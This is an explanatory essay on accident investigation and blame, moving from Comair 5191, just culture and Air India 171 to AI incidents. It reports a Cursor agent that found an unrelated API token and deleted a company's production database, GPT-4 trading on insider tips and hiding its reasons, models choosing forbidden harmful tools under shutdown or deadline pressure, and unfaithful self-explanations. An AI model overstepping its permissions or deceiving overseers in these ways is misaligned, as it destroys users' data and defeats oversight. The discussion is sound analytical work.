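Comair 5191 has become a test case for several methods. *Analysis of Comair flight 5191 with the Functional Resonance Accident Model*, by Hollnagel, Pruchnicki and colleagues, applies FRAM. Analysts using this method list the activities that normally make the work succeed, then look for ways that everyday variation in them could combine to cause trouble. *Comparing linear and system theoretic risk models in aviation* compares CAST with the bowtie, a diagram that links a hazard to its consequences and shows the barriers in between.

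Agreement between such studies would be weaker evidence than it might seem. Two of the four people behind the FRAM analysis worked at the pilots' union. One of them, Shawn Pruchnicki, was a friend of Nelson's and had introduced him to human factors.

Analysts who reuse an official investigation also tend to start with its conclusions. In *A STAMP model of the Überlingen aircraft collision accident*, Wong (2004) studied the 2002 collision of two aircraft over southern Germany. The recommendations agreed with those in the official report and added several new ones. The additions may be valuable, but anyone who starts from a finished report can add to its recommendations. A fairer test would give the same raw evidence to separate teams, each using a different method, before any of them had seen the official conclusions.

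Even then, a comparison would show only which causes each team noticed, because nobody has a correct list to check them against. Researchers can more easily check whether people using the same method agree. HFACS suits this best, since two people can code the same reports separately and compare their tallies. Johnson and Holloway did something similar with their own categories, and their figures for the share of causes that were human error in the same Canadian reports differed by 19 percentage points. People drawing an AcciMap or a CAST diagram can disagree about more, because they also choose which items to include.

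The methods still have some use, because a diagram shows readers what the analyst included and lets them object to a particular arrow. But CAST seems unlikely to be much less subjective than an ordinary investigation, because its central step is to work out what other people believed.

### Do the methods prevent accidents?

There seems to be no good evidence that companies or regulators that use these methods have fewer accidents than those that don't. The studies in Hulme and colleagues' review analysed past accidents. To test whether a method prevents accidents, researchers would have to follow organisations after they adopted it and compare them with similar ones that had not.

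Serious accidents are so rare that an investigation method could work well without researchers being able to tell. Comair had gone almost ten years without one before the Lexington crash. Suppose that 20 airlines each have a serious accident once every ten years on average, and that ten of them adopt a method that halves their risk. Over the next five years, those ten would have 2.5 accidents on average and the other ten would have five. But even if the method did nothing, the ten that adopted it would have three or fewer about a quarter of the time.

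The effort these methods require is harder to justify when their benefit is uncertain. Nelson's analysis took up a whole master's thesis, even though he could draw on interviews and technical reports that NTSB staff had already produced. A company can't do this for every minor injury. The Energy Institute's *Reporting, investigating and learning from incidents, accidents and events* (2026) advises companies to prioritise which incidents they investigate, even though it notes that regulators want more rigorous analyses of underlying causes.

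The most remote causes are the hardest to test. Comair was in bankruptcy in 2006 and demanding large pay cuts from its pilots. Nelson argues that the company's threats distracted them from their work. The crew discussed money before leaving the gate and hiring at other airlines while taxiing. But pilots at prosperous airlines break the rule against idle conversation too, and one flight can't show whether this crew would have kept quiet if their jobs had been secure. Nelson's position in the union gave him a reason to favour this explanation, although he criticised the union for having no representative at Lexington.

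Slides published by the Norwegian research institute SINTEF defend looking for such causes with the example of smoking, which causes lung cancer even though some people with lung cancer never smoked. This is a good reply to anyone who insists that a cause must always be present. But researchers learned that smoking is dangerous by comparing large numbers of smokers and non-smokers, whereas Nelson had only one crash to examine.

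After the Lexington crash, an industry study led by the FAA made a rough comparison of airports, using cases between 1981 and 2006 in which aircraft had taken off from the wrong runway or lined up on it. The FAA gives the total as 80 in one part of its account and 117 in another. The errors occurred most often at four airports, in Cleveland, Houston, Salt Lake City and Miami. The study identified five features they shared, including runways that begin close together and a short distance from the terminal to the runway. The airport in Lexington had three of these features.

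Errors clustering at the same airports are better evidence that layout matters than any diagram of one accident, because careless pilots are unlikely to be concentrated at those airports by chance. The evidence still isn't conclusive, because busy airports will have more errors simply from having more flights, and other airports may share the same layout features without having many errors. The FAA could settle this by comparing errors per 100,000 departures at airports with and without each feature.

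## When the operator is at fault

Analysts who use AcciMap or CAST can keep adding remote causes until they run out of evidence. James Reason's work on latent conditions had encouraged investigators to look for such causes, but he later worried that they had gone too far. In a 1999 paper, he asked whether they were searching too widely for the factors behind accidents.

### The case for individual responsibility

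Reason argued that remote conditions explain too little. They usually affect many workplaces for years, whether or not anyone has an accident, so they can't explain why one happened in a particular place on a particular day. Comair, for example, was in bankruptcy during every flight it operated in the summer of 2006, but only one crew took off from the wrong runway. The actions of the people on the spot are more likely to distinguish the day of the accident from an ordinary day. Managers also often can't change remote conditions.

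If thousands of people work under the same pressure and nearly all of them do the job properly, the pressure can't be the whole reason one of them did not. This makes remote conditions a poor excuse, but it doesn't show that they are harmless, since a bankruptcy could still raise the risk slightly on every flight.

Punishment can also change what people do when they have a real choice. In 2001 Shults and colleagues reviewed studies of police checkpoints for drunk drivers and found that crashes involving alcohol typically fell by about a fifth, without any redesign of cars or roads.

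Two American doctors prominent in the patient safety movement, Robert Wachter and Peter Pronovost, made a similar case about hospitals in *Balancing "No Blame" with Accountability in Patient Safety* (2009). They agreed that most errors are slips by competent people, and that blaming those people achieves nothing. But they thought hospitals had stretched this principle to cover staff who ignored rules. Their main example was hand-washing, which prevents infections. Despite years of campaigns, staff in many hospitals washed their hands only 30 to 70 per cent of the time. A doctor who can't find a sink or a gel dispenser has an excuse, but one who keeps walking past a dispenser at every door is choosing not to wash, which puts patients at risk.

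Wachter and Pronovost proposed specific penalties for people who kept breaking a safety rule after a warning. Someone who repeatedly failed to clean their hands would lose the right to treat patients for a week, and a surgeon who repeatedly skipped the safety check before an operation would lose access to the operating theatre for two weeks. The penalties would apply only if good evidence supported the rule, staff knew about it, managers had made it easy to follow, and the hospital monitored everyone fairly. Few of the rules that operators broke at the Dutch coke factory would have met these conditions. Wachter and Pronovost argued for the penalties but did not test them, so their article can't show that the penalties would reduce infections.

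Marie Bismark and colleagues (2013) examined 18,907 formal complaints that Australian patients made against 11,148 doctors over about 11 years. They found that 3 per cent of the country's doctors accounted for 49 per cent of the complaints, and 1 per cent accounted for a quarter. If systems explained nearly everything, trouble should also be spread fairly evenly among people doing similar work.

Some of this concentration would occur by chance. If the same number of complaints fell at random on 70,000 doctors, roughly the size of the Australian profession at the time, about 3 per cent of the doctors would receive two or more. Those doctors would account for 24 per cent of all complaints, which is half the actual share.

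The pattern over time is more persuasive. If complaints fell at random, every doctor would have about a 5 per cent chance of receiving one in the next two years. Bismark and colleagues found that a doctor who had just received a third complaint had a 57 per cent chance of another within two years. These doctors were much more consistent than the supposedly accident-prone workers psychologists had once tried to identify.

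But a complaint isn't proof of an error. About 61 per cent of the complaints concerned clinical care, while 23 per cent concerned communication, including rudeness. Plastic surgeons had about twice the risk of general practitioners, probably partly because of their work and their patients' expectations. The study shows that a small group of doctors predictably attracts complaints, but not how far the doctors are at fault. A regulator still has good reason to look closely at a doctor with three complaints. Even an article in Nuclear Engineering International that generally opposes blaming operators accepts that an employer may have to move someone who makes far more errors than a normal person would.

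### Three questions about an act

Employers who accept both sides of this argument need a way to tell an honest error from recklessness. A just culture is a policy that protects people who report honest errors but still holds them to account for recklessness. Reason published an influential flow chart for making the distinction in 1997. Versions differ, and some also ask about drugs, training and the person's record, but most include three questions:

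1. Did the person intend the act?
2. Was the rule workable?
3. Would a comparable colleague have done the same in that situation?

If the act was a slip, the first question is usually enough to decide the case, because the threat of punishment can't deter people from doing what they never meant to do. For the third question, called the substitution test, the investigator imagines someone of similar training and experience in the operator's place, knowing only what the operator knew. If that person might well have done the same, it is unfair to punish the operator and pointless to replace them.

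Aircraft mechanics' use of unofficial notes is an example of a routine violation. Dekker cites research which found that almost all mechanics used such notes because the official documents were not available in a form that suited the work. He adds that about a third of maintenance jobs could not be done by following the formal procedures.

Three pilots acted recklessly when they flew a Northwest Airlines Boeing 727 from Fargo, North Dakota, to Minneapolis on the morning of 8 March 1990 after a long evening in a bar. The captain had drunk at least 15 rum and colas. The plane landed safely with 91 passengers on board.

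| | A mechanic who works from private notes | The captain from Fargo |
|---|---|---|
| Did the person intend the act? | Yes, but meant no harm | Yes, but meant no harm |
| Was the rule workable? | Often not | Yes, he could have reported sick |
| Would a comparable colleague have done the same? | Almost certainly | Very unlikely |
| Reasonable response | Improve the manuals | Take him off flying and consider prosecution |

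Both men broke a rule on purpose, so the first question doesn't separate their cases. The distinction depends mostly on the second question, and the answer may change from job to job. A mechanic who uses private notes on a task that the manual covers well has a weaker excuse. A supervisor might sensibly warn that mechanic before considering anything harsher.

Neither column includes the outcome. The answers for a mechanic whose notes contain an error would be the same if the plane crashed, and the answers for the captain would be the same if he had hit a hangar. Ignoring the outcome is difficult in practice. The anaesthetists who judged the same care more harshly when the injury was permanent were, in effect, applying the substitution test to a colleague. An employer could reduce the problem by describing the case to several experienced people without telling them the outcome.

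It also matters which colleagues an operator is compared with. The captain's first officer and flight engineer had also been drinking, and both flew. Compared only with the rest of his crew, his behaviour would seem normal. Comparing him with airline pilots in general gives a different answer, but the right comparison is less obvious when a bad habit has spread through a whole company. Uber, for example, had already found its test drivers using their phones, but that doesn't make it acceptable to stream a television show at the wheel.

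Dekker uses the substitution test differently. He holds that people's actions have to make sense to them at the time, given what they know. If an action would make no sense to others in the same position, he suspects sabotage or a psychiatric disorder, both extremely rare causes of industrial disasters. This leaves almost no room for ordinary recklessness. A driver who speeds to get home for a football match is at fault, even though the decision makes sense to the driver and to most other people.

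Kroll and colleagues take the more moderate position that investigators should generally assume operators acted in good faith, which is close to CAST's starting assumption. Evidence such as a blood test could still show otherwise.

### Who draws the line

In *Just culture: who gets to draw the line?* (2009), Dekker argued that culpability depends mostly on who has the power to decide it, and is not a property of the act. A prosecutor, a manager and a fellow controller can each describe the same event accurately and reach different conclusions. He objected that supporters of just culture talk as if there were a line between acceptable and unacceptable acts and the only difficulty were finding it.

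A mid-air collision over Yugoslavia in 1976, which killed 176 people, shows what he meant. According to *Nuclear Engineering International*, the air traffic controllers were overworked and had poor equipment. One of them went to look for his relief, who was late, and left an assistant alone for eight minutes. The assistant made a slip that led to the collision. The first of the three questions would have cleared him, but the decision was up to a court, which sentenced him to seven years in prison. The authorities released him after two years, following widespread protests.

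Employers have a conflict of interest as well. The manager who decides whether a rule was workable may have written it. Supervisors at the coke factory objected to violations that some of them also committed, and could have used a just-culture flow chart to discipline staff for the same violations.

Dekker's objection is a strong reason to choose the judges carefully, for instance by including people who do the job and excluding the operator's own manager, but a weaker reason not to draw a line at all. Someone has to decide whether the captain from Fargo may fly again, and refusing to decide would mean letting him. People disagree about hard cases, but prosecutors, managers and pilots would all have put that captain on the wrong side of the line. Dekker does want operators held accountable, but he would rather they explain what happened and help put it right than be punished.

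### What punishment does to reporting

Operators see many hazards before anyone else, and they may keep quiet if they could lose their jobs for speaking up. On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots but had no good way to warn TWA's.

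The Federal Aviation Administration responded by setting up a national scheme for reporting such incidents. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the reports went to NASA, which had no power to punish them. NASA runs the scheme, called the Aviation Safety Reporting System, and removes names before sharing what it learns. A pilot who reports within ten days can normally avoid a penalty for breaking a rule if the violation was inadvertent and involved no crime or accident.

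NASA received about 400 reports a month in the early years and more than 8,000 a month by the late 2010s. Protection doesn't account for all of the increase, because airlines later set up their own schemes and began passing reports on to NASA.

In 2001 Denmark's parliament passed a law that made reports by air traffic controllers confidential and protected those who made them, except in cases such as gross negligence. Controllers had filed about 15 reports the year before, and they filed about 980 in the first year of the new scheme. Most of the increase came from minor events, but reports of aircraft getting too close together also rose, from about 15 to between 40 and 50. The law also made it an offence not to report, so some controllers may have reported to avoid punishment for staying silent rather than because the law protected them.

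Prosecuting operators can also reduce incident reporting. In December 1998, a Delta Air Lines jet at Amsterdam abandoned its take-off because another aircraft was being towed across the runway. Nobody was hurt, but Dutch prosecutors charged the controllers. Incident reports from controllers then fell by about half.

These are before-and-after comparisons, and the figures came mostly from organisations that wanted protection for controllers. But it is hard to believe that Danish controllers suddenly had 65 times as many incidents, or that a court case made Dutch controllers twice as careful. The evidence that punishment discourages reporting is fairly good. There is much less evidence that more reports lead to fewer accidents, although a report from the United crew might well have saved 92 people if it had reached TWA.

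Dekker goes too far in calling threats of punishment "invariably counterproductive" on the grounds that operators learn to avoid getting caught instead of avoiding errors. Police checkpoints work, and the American and Danish schemes both exclude serious misconduct from protection without deterring people from reporting ordinary mistakes. The captain from Fargo would not have reported himself even without the threat of punishment. Uncertainty is the greater danger, because controllers who can't tell whether a prosecutor will treat a slip as a crime have good reason to say nothing.

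### Finding a cause and assigning liability

An operator can cause an accident without being at fault, as the assistant in Yugoslavia did. Operators can also be at fault when no accident happens. The captain from Fargo landed his passengers safely, but a judge sent him to prison for 16 months.

An investigator establishes a cause by asking whether the accident would have happened without the act. A court asks what the person's duty was, whether they failed in it and, in a criminal case, what they intended or knew. The court may also need proof beyond reasonable doubt. A safety investigator can recommend a better switch because the old one might have contributed to a crash, but a possible contribution shouldn't be enough to convict anyone.

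International aviation rules therefore keep the two inquiries apart. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty on civil aviation, the sole objective of a safety investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability, and any legal proceedings should be separate. Investigators need witnesses to talk freely, including about their own mistakes, whereas a suspect in a criminal case usually has the right to remain silent. If prosecutors could use everything a pilot told a safety investigator, pilots would have good reason to say very little. Safety recommendations also can't wait for years of trials and appeals.

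The separation is never complete, because lawyers and journalists read safety reports too. Annex 13 also lets national authorities release protected evidence for use in court if they decide that the benefit outweighs the harm to future investigations. Dekker worries about arrangements that leave this kind of decision to the authorities.

### Air India 171

On 12 June 2025, an Air India Boeing 787 bound for London crashed seconds after taking off from Ahmedabad, killing 241 people on board and 19 on the ground. India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (AAIB) published a preliminary report a month later. Within seconds of take-off, the switches that control fuel to the two engines had moved from "run" to "cutoff", one after the other (News On AIR, *AAIB preliminary report reveals fuel cutoff switches transitioned from RUN to CUTOFF*, 2025). On the cockpit recording, one pilot asked the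 other why he had cut off the fuel, and the other replied that he had not. The AAIB drew no conclusions and assigned no blame (Fortune, 2025).

The switches returned to "run" about ten seconds later, and the engines had begun to restart, but the plane was too low. The preliminary report also mentioned a 2018 bulletin in which the American regulator warned that the locking feature on some Boeing fuel switches might not be engaged. The bulletin was only advisory, and Air India had not carried out the inspections it suggested.

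These findings identify the loss of fuel to both engines as an immediate cause of the crash, in which both pilots died. The findings don't establish who or what moved the switches, or whether anyone meant to, so even the first of the three just-culture questions has no official answer.

The final report was still not public on 18 November 2026, when the government told India's Supreme Court that the investigation was in its final stage and asked for another two to three weeks. In July it had promised the court a sealed draft by early October. *'Ahmedabad Air India crash probe in final stages'* (Mohanty, 2026) reports that the AAIB has prepared a transcript of the cockpit recording and conducted a "psychological autopsy", a study of a person's state of mind before death. The bureau says Indian law absolutely forbids it to disclose the recording to the public or any outside committee.

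Pilots' associations objected from the start. In July 2025 the Airline Pilots' Association of India complained that the investigation seemed to presume the pilots' guilt. Bilkul Online's *'They do not fly to kill people'* (2026) reports that the Federation of Indian Pilots has since called for a judicial inquiry. According to Mid-day's *Air India crash* (2026), the federation also asked for new simulator tests to check when the plane's ram air turbine deployed. The turbine is a small emergency generator that drops into the airflow when the aircraft loses its main power. If it deployed before the switches moved, something else had probably gone wrong first.

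In August the Federation asked to meet the investigators to discuss matters such as the assumptions behind their simulator tests, the cockpit workload and the warning systems. IANS's *AI-171 crash probe* (2026) notes that the Supreme Court had already recorded a government assurance that the investigators would consider the Federation's suggestions. In September the Federation asked to join any independent review of the draft report, arguing that someone should examine the technical discrepancies before the AAIB settled its findings.

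In February 2026, an Air India pilot reported a defective fuel switch on a flight from London to Bengaluru. Boeing, which has an obvious interest in the result, examined the locking mechanism and found nothing abnormal, according to The New Indian Express' *Govt says Boeing found no fault in Dreamliner fuel switch* (2026). That was a different aircraft, so the finding doesn't show whether the switches on Flight 171 were defective.

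The Federation has an interest too, since it represents pilots, as did the union that supported the Comair crew. The AAIB belongs to the same ministry that oversees Indian aviation. Confidentiality protects pilots in general, because crews might speak less freely in the cockpit if they expected the public to hear them. In this case it also prevents the Federation from checking the transcript. The Federation's question about the turbine should be easier to settle than any question about intent, because investigators can compare the recorded flight data with simulator tests and publish the comparison without releasing what the pilots said.

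## User error or rogue AI: how blame is assigned for AI incidents

Investigators have not yet told the public who or what moved the fuel switches on Flight 171. After an AI incident, this question is often easier to answer because software usually keeps a log of the commands an AI agent ran. People then argue about whether to blame the person using the agent, the companies that built and installed it, or the model itself.

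### The Kiro outage

In mid-December 2025, a 13-hour outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, affected Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing four people familiar with the matter, that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes to the system, and that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

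Amazon told the newspaper that this was "user error, not AI error" and that an AI tool was involved only by coincidence. In a statement on its website, Amazon blamed a misconfigured role, a set of permissions that gave someone more access than intended. It said any developer tool, or a person typing commands, could have caused the same problem. It added that the disruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customer had contacted the company about it.

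The two accounts agree on more than their tone suggests. According to employees who spoke to the Financial Times, Amazon treated its AI tools, including Kiro, as an extension of the engineer using them and gave them the same permissions. AWS normally required a second person to approve such changes, but the engineers involved didn't ask for it. Amazon said that by default Kiro requests authorisation before acting, and that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Amazon's statement doesn't establish whether the engineer approved the deletion or had set up Kiro not to ask.

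Each party stopped the causal chain at a different link.

| Source of the account | Where the explanation stops | What it suggests fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | A role with too many permissions | Access controls |
| A senior AWS employee | Engineers who let the agent work "without intervention" | Human supervision |
| OECD incident monitor | A malfunction of Kiro | The agent |
| Financial Times | Amazon's push to get staff to use AI tools | Management targets |

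The third row comes from *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), an entry in the AI incident database of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). An AI system wrote the entry from news coverage, and the OECD warns readers not to treat it as an official view. The entry is weak evidence that Kiro malfunctioned, though people may well count it in statistics later.

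"User error" is an odd name for what Amazon described. Someone set up the role before Kiro deleted anything, and that person may not have been the engineer using Kiro. The excess permissions were a latent condition, in the terms Reason used for the Zeebrugge ferry. Amazon therefore traced the incident to something earlier than the operator's last action, but still called it user error. Its fixes also went beyond the individual operator. It made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, the ones customers use, and gave staff more training.

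Amazon is right that any tool could have caused the outage, because the permissions made the deletion possible whoever or whatever issued the command. But how likely the deletion was depended on who or what was using the permissions. If an engineer with too much access mistakenly deleted a live system in one task out of 10,000, and an agent with the same access did so in one out of 500, handing the task to the agent would make the accident 20 times as likely. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it gave no error rates with or without them, so outsiders can't check.

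Amazon sells Kiro to other companies, so it has a reason to prefer an explanation that protects the product's reputation. The employees who spoke to the Financial Times were anonymous, and some were already sceptical of AI tools. The two sides also disagreed about an earlier incident, which three employees linked to another Amazon tool, Q Developer. Amazon first told the newspaper that "both instances" were user error and that the earlier one had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. It then said on its website that the claim that a second event had affected AWS was "entirely false". Both statements can be true if the earlier fault was purely internal, but someone who read only the website statement might conclude that the earlier incident never happened.

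### The pressure to use the tool

According to the Financial Times, Amazon's managers wanted 80 per cent of developers to use AI for coding every week and tracked who did. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* mentions both the target and the monthly fee Amazon charges customers for Kiro.

A target for using AI agents resembles the cost pressure in Rasmussen's account of migration to the boundary, because it rewards engineers for handing work to an agent and gives them nothing extra for checking it. Engineers who have watched an agent do fifty small jobs correctly may stop reading its plans closely, much as the technician at the chemical works stopped making a check that never found anything.

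But an engineer could have met this target by asking an AI tool to write one test a week. The target didn't require anyone to let Kiro change a live system on its own, and the Financial Times offers no evidence that the engineer used Kiro because of it. To show that the target mattered, someone would have to compare teams that had it with teams that didn't.

In March 2026 Amazon faced a similar dispute about its retail website. According to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), a briefing note for an engineers' meeting described a "trend of incidents" and linked it to "Gen-AI assisted changes", among other things. The note's contributing factors included new uses of generative AI for which "best practices and safeguards are not yet fully established". Fortune (2026), citing CNBC, reports that someone deleted the reference to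 AI before the meeting.

In a second rebuttal, Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, and none involved code written by AI. In that incident, it said, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. The company called this a user error too, but admitted that its systems had let the error have a "broader impact than it should have". It also denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI.

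The engineer made a mistake by trusting a tool that the employer supplied and urged staff to use. But someone had also left the old page on the wiki, and the tool repeated it without any warning that would have made the engineer check. The original list of contributing factors was closer than "user error" to what an accident investigator would write. The deleted phrase doesn't prove a cover-up, since managers often correct drafts and this one may have been wrong.

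### PocketOS and the written confession

On 24 April 2026, PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, lost its production database to a coding agent. The agent was Cursor, made by a San Francisco company of the same name, and it was running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model.

The agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system where developers can test changes safely. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, it ran into a problem with its credentials, looked for a workaround, and found an API token, which works like a password for software, in an unrelated file. The token gave access to Railway, the company that hosted the database. The agent used it to delete a storage volume that held the production data, and Railway's system did not require confirmation.

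PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident on social media in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent deleted the production data and all the volume-level backups in nine seconds. Crane blamed "systemic failures across two heavily-marketed vendors". Like critics of operator-error verdicts, he argued for looking beyond the immediate error, but his position was unusual because he ran the company that had been using the agent and was blaming its suppliers.

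It could also have led back to PocketOS. The Freedom of the Press Foundation attributes the loss partly to a decision to give the agent access to production. "Decision" may be too strong, because on Brinsa's account the agent found the token in a file unrelated to its task. Still, someone had created a token that could delete live data and left it where the agent could read it. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, lists Crane as a deployer, meaning a person or organisation that puts an AI system to use.

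Railway's part in the loss is easier to assess than anyone's blame. The backups were so closely tied to the volume that one command destroyed both. In defence in depth, a shared cause of failure like this can make two defences little better than one. A confirmation step or a delay before permanent deletion would have protected PocketOS from this agent, a different agent or a tired employee. Railway helped to recover the data and improved its safeguards. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that both Crane and Railway confirmed the recovery, after a crisis that Crane said lasted 30 hours.

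The story became famous for the agent's "confession". When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it listed the safety rules it had broken. The list is good evidence that the model had access to the rules when it wrote the reply, but it doesn't reliably show why the model had ignored them earlier. A language model asked to explain an action generates a plausible explanation, whether or not it describes the process that led to the action.

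Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) that a model's explanation of its answer can omit what influenced it. They gave models example questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then often chose A on new questions where it was wrong. Their explanations sounded sensible but almost never mentioned the pattern in the examples. Human operators also invent reasons after the event, as some of the workers at the Dutch coke factory may have done. Investigators would be unwise to rely on either kind of statement instead of the log.

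### Misuse as a defence

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that the chatbot had encouraged him and discouraged him from seeking help. In its November answer, OpenAI argued that, to the extent anything had "caused" the death, his own "misuse" of the product was one cause.

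OpenAI pointed to its terms of use, which required anyone under 18 to have a parent's permission, banned the use of ChatGPT for self-harm and forbade users to bypass its safety measures. The company also said that ChatGPT had urged the boy more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had had suicidal thoughts long before using it. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming the boy for using ChatGPT the way it was designed to work.

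In the Kiro outage, the supposed user error harmed other people. Here the user himself died, so the charge of blaming the victim applies as directly as it did in the brakemen's case. Like the rule books that forbade shunters to stand between wagons, the terms of use let the company say that he had broken a rule but did little to stop anyone from breaking it.

The user-error defence can still be reasonable in law, because a manufacturer shouldn't have to pay for every strange thing someone does with its product. California's standard jury instructions therefore let misuse defeat a product-liability claim, but only if it was so extraordinary that the manufacturer couldn't reasonably have foreseen it. Less extraordinary misuse may still reduce the damages.

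OpenAI's own publications make it hard to deny that suicidal users were foreseeable. In October 2025 the company estimated that 0.15 per cent of its weekly users had conversations containing explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people a week. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI also acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. It published both statements after the death, so they don't prove what it knew before, but a use this common can hardly be called extraordinary. The statements also don't prove that ChatGPT caused the death, which is a separate question from misuse. The misuse defence is a claim in a court filing, and OpenAI would have to prove it.

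### When people say the model went rogue

Blaming the model shifts blame away from the user. In August 2026, the Office of Rep. Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* said OpenAI's models went "rogue" that July when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. It added that a human who did the same would have committed a felony.

Critics think this language excuses the people who gave the model its goals and permissions. Brinsa's example is PocketOS, where the written rules prohibited the deletion but the token allowed it. Someone chose the model, connected it to tools, gave it credentials and decided which actions would need approval.

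Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, has taken a similar position. At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, he promised to keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* quotes his argument that when people tell a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool. Ferguson also said that when companies had claimed an AI system slipped out of control, the audit trails later showed it doing what it had been told. According to the Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers*, he suggested that developers should be liable if they instruct agents in a cybersecurity test that leads to a real hack.

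Ferguson does not hold developers responsible for everything their products do. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), he opposed an FTC case against Rytr, a company whose writing tool could generate consumer reviews from a user's prompts. He thought a company should not be liable merely because a customer might use a general-purpose tool to deceive people. The FTC set aside its order against Rytr in December 2025. His two positions are consistent if liability depends on what a company did, knew and instructed, and not simply on what its product can do.

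Ferguson's comparison with a tool works well for an agent that carries out a reckless instruction, but badly for PocketOS, where the agent did something its instructions prohibited, as a hammer never does. Saying that the agent "did what it was told" would be accurate only if someone had told it to delete the database.

Ferguson's position also suits the government he serves. President Trump has called fears about AI a hoax and said existing laws are enough to deal with any harm. If agents never act outside their instructions, the case for new rules is weaker. Ferguson may still be right, but his account deserves the same scepticism as Amazon's because his agency also has an interest in it.

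Not everyone who uses the word "rogue" wants to excuse companies. Lieu's page used it when calling for a kill switch. On 30 September Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, chaired a hearing with "Rogue AI" in its title and argued that "if you break it, you pay for it" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). This set him against much of his own party, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

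The label protects companies more where the law depends on intent. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, applies to a person who accesses a computer intentionally. The law professor Paul Ohm told the hearing that an agent's actions are not independent of its creators, but that hacking laws are poorly suited to holding anyone liable for them. If a company did not intend the break-in, and the agent isn't a person, there may be nobody to convict. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the same gap in the White House's plan to rely on lawsuits instead of new rules. Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy have proposed a bill to close it. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that the bill would make both developers and those who run agents criminally and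 civilly liable for hacking.

Civil courts have been less receptive to the excuse. In 2024 Air Canada tried to avoid paying a customer whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. A Canadian tribunal took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, rejected this, and ordered the airline to pay. Since January 2026, California has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a civil case by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still argue that they didn't cause the harm, or that someone else was also at fault.

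### The model as a real cause

The model may still have contributed to what happened. An investigator can test for a cause by changing one thing and keeping everything else the same. If two models receive the same task, rules and permissions, and only one deletes the database, the explanation is the difference between the models, not the permissions they shared.

Reason's complaint about remote conditions applies here too. Thousands of developers leave tokens in files, and most agents don't use them to delete anything. The token left in a file made the PocketOS loss possible, but it doesn't explain why this agent, on this task, treated a credential problem as a reason to look for other credentials. Part of the explanation may be the model's disposition, its tendency to act in a certain way in a certain kind of situation.

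A model's disposition to break rules also has causes. Developers train agents partly by rewarding them for completing tasks. If the scoring doesn't detect that an agent broke a rule on the way, training can strengthen the habit. The disposition is then a latent condition that the developer left in the model, perhaps long before any customer uses it. Calling the model "rogue" excuses the developer only if the explanation leaves out how the model was trained.

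### Experiments on agents under pressure

Several research teams have tested whether agents break rules more often when they face deadlines or targets. In 2023 Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, had the model GPT-4 run a simulated investment portfolio. It received an insider tip and a message from its manager about the firm's poor results. GPT-4 usually traded on the tip, although it had been told this was illegal, and then usually hid the reason from the manager. It did so less often when the researchers removed the sources of pressure.

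A much larger study, *PropensityBench* by Udari Madhushani Sehwag and colleagues (2025), put a dozen models through nearly 6,000 scenarios in cybersecurity, biological and chemical security, and self-proliferation, in which an AI system spreads copies of itself. Each model had a task and a set of simulated tools, some safe and one harmful, and was told not to use the harmful one. The researchers then sent up to a dozen messages that steadily raised the pressure, with approaching deadlines, financial losses or threats to shut the model down.

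On average, the models chose the harmful tool in about 19 per cent of scenarios without pressure and about 47 per cent under pressure. The range between models was wider than the effect of pressure. Under pressure, OpenAI's o3 chose the harmful tool in 10.5 per cent of scenarios and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 79 per cent. When the researchers gave the harmful tools innocent names but kept their descriptions, the average rose by another 17 percentage points. Some of the earlier restraint therefore seems to have been a reaction to alarming names rather than to the consequences.

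Miles Li and colleagues wrote 40 scenarios for *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). In each, an agent does office work over several steps and has a measurable performance target that conflicts with legal, ethical or safety constraints. One version of each scenario commands the agent to achieve the result. The other only ties the agent's performance to the target, so any cheating originates with the agent.

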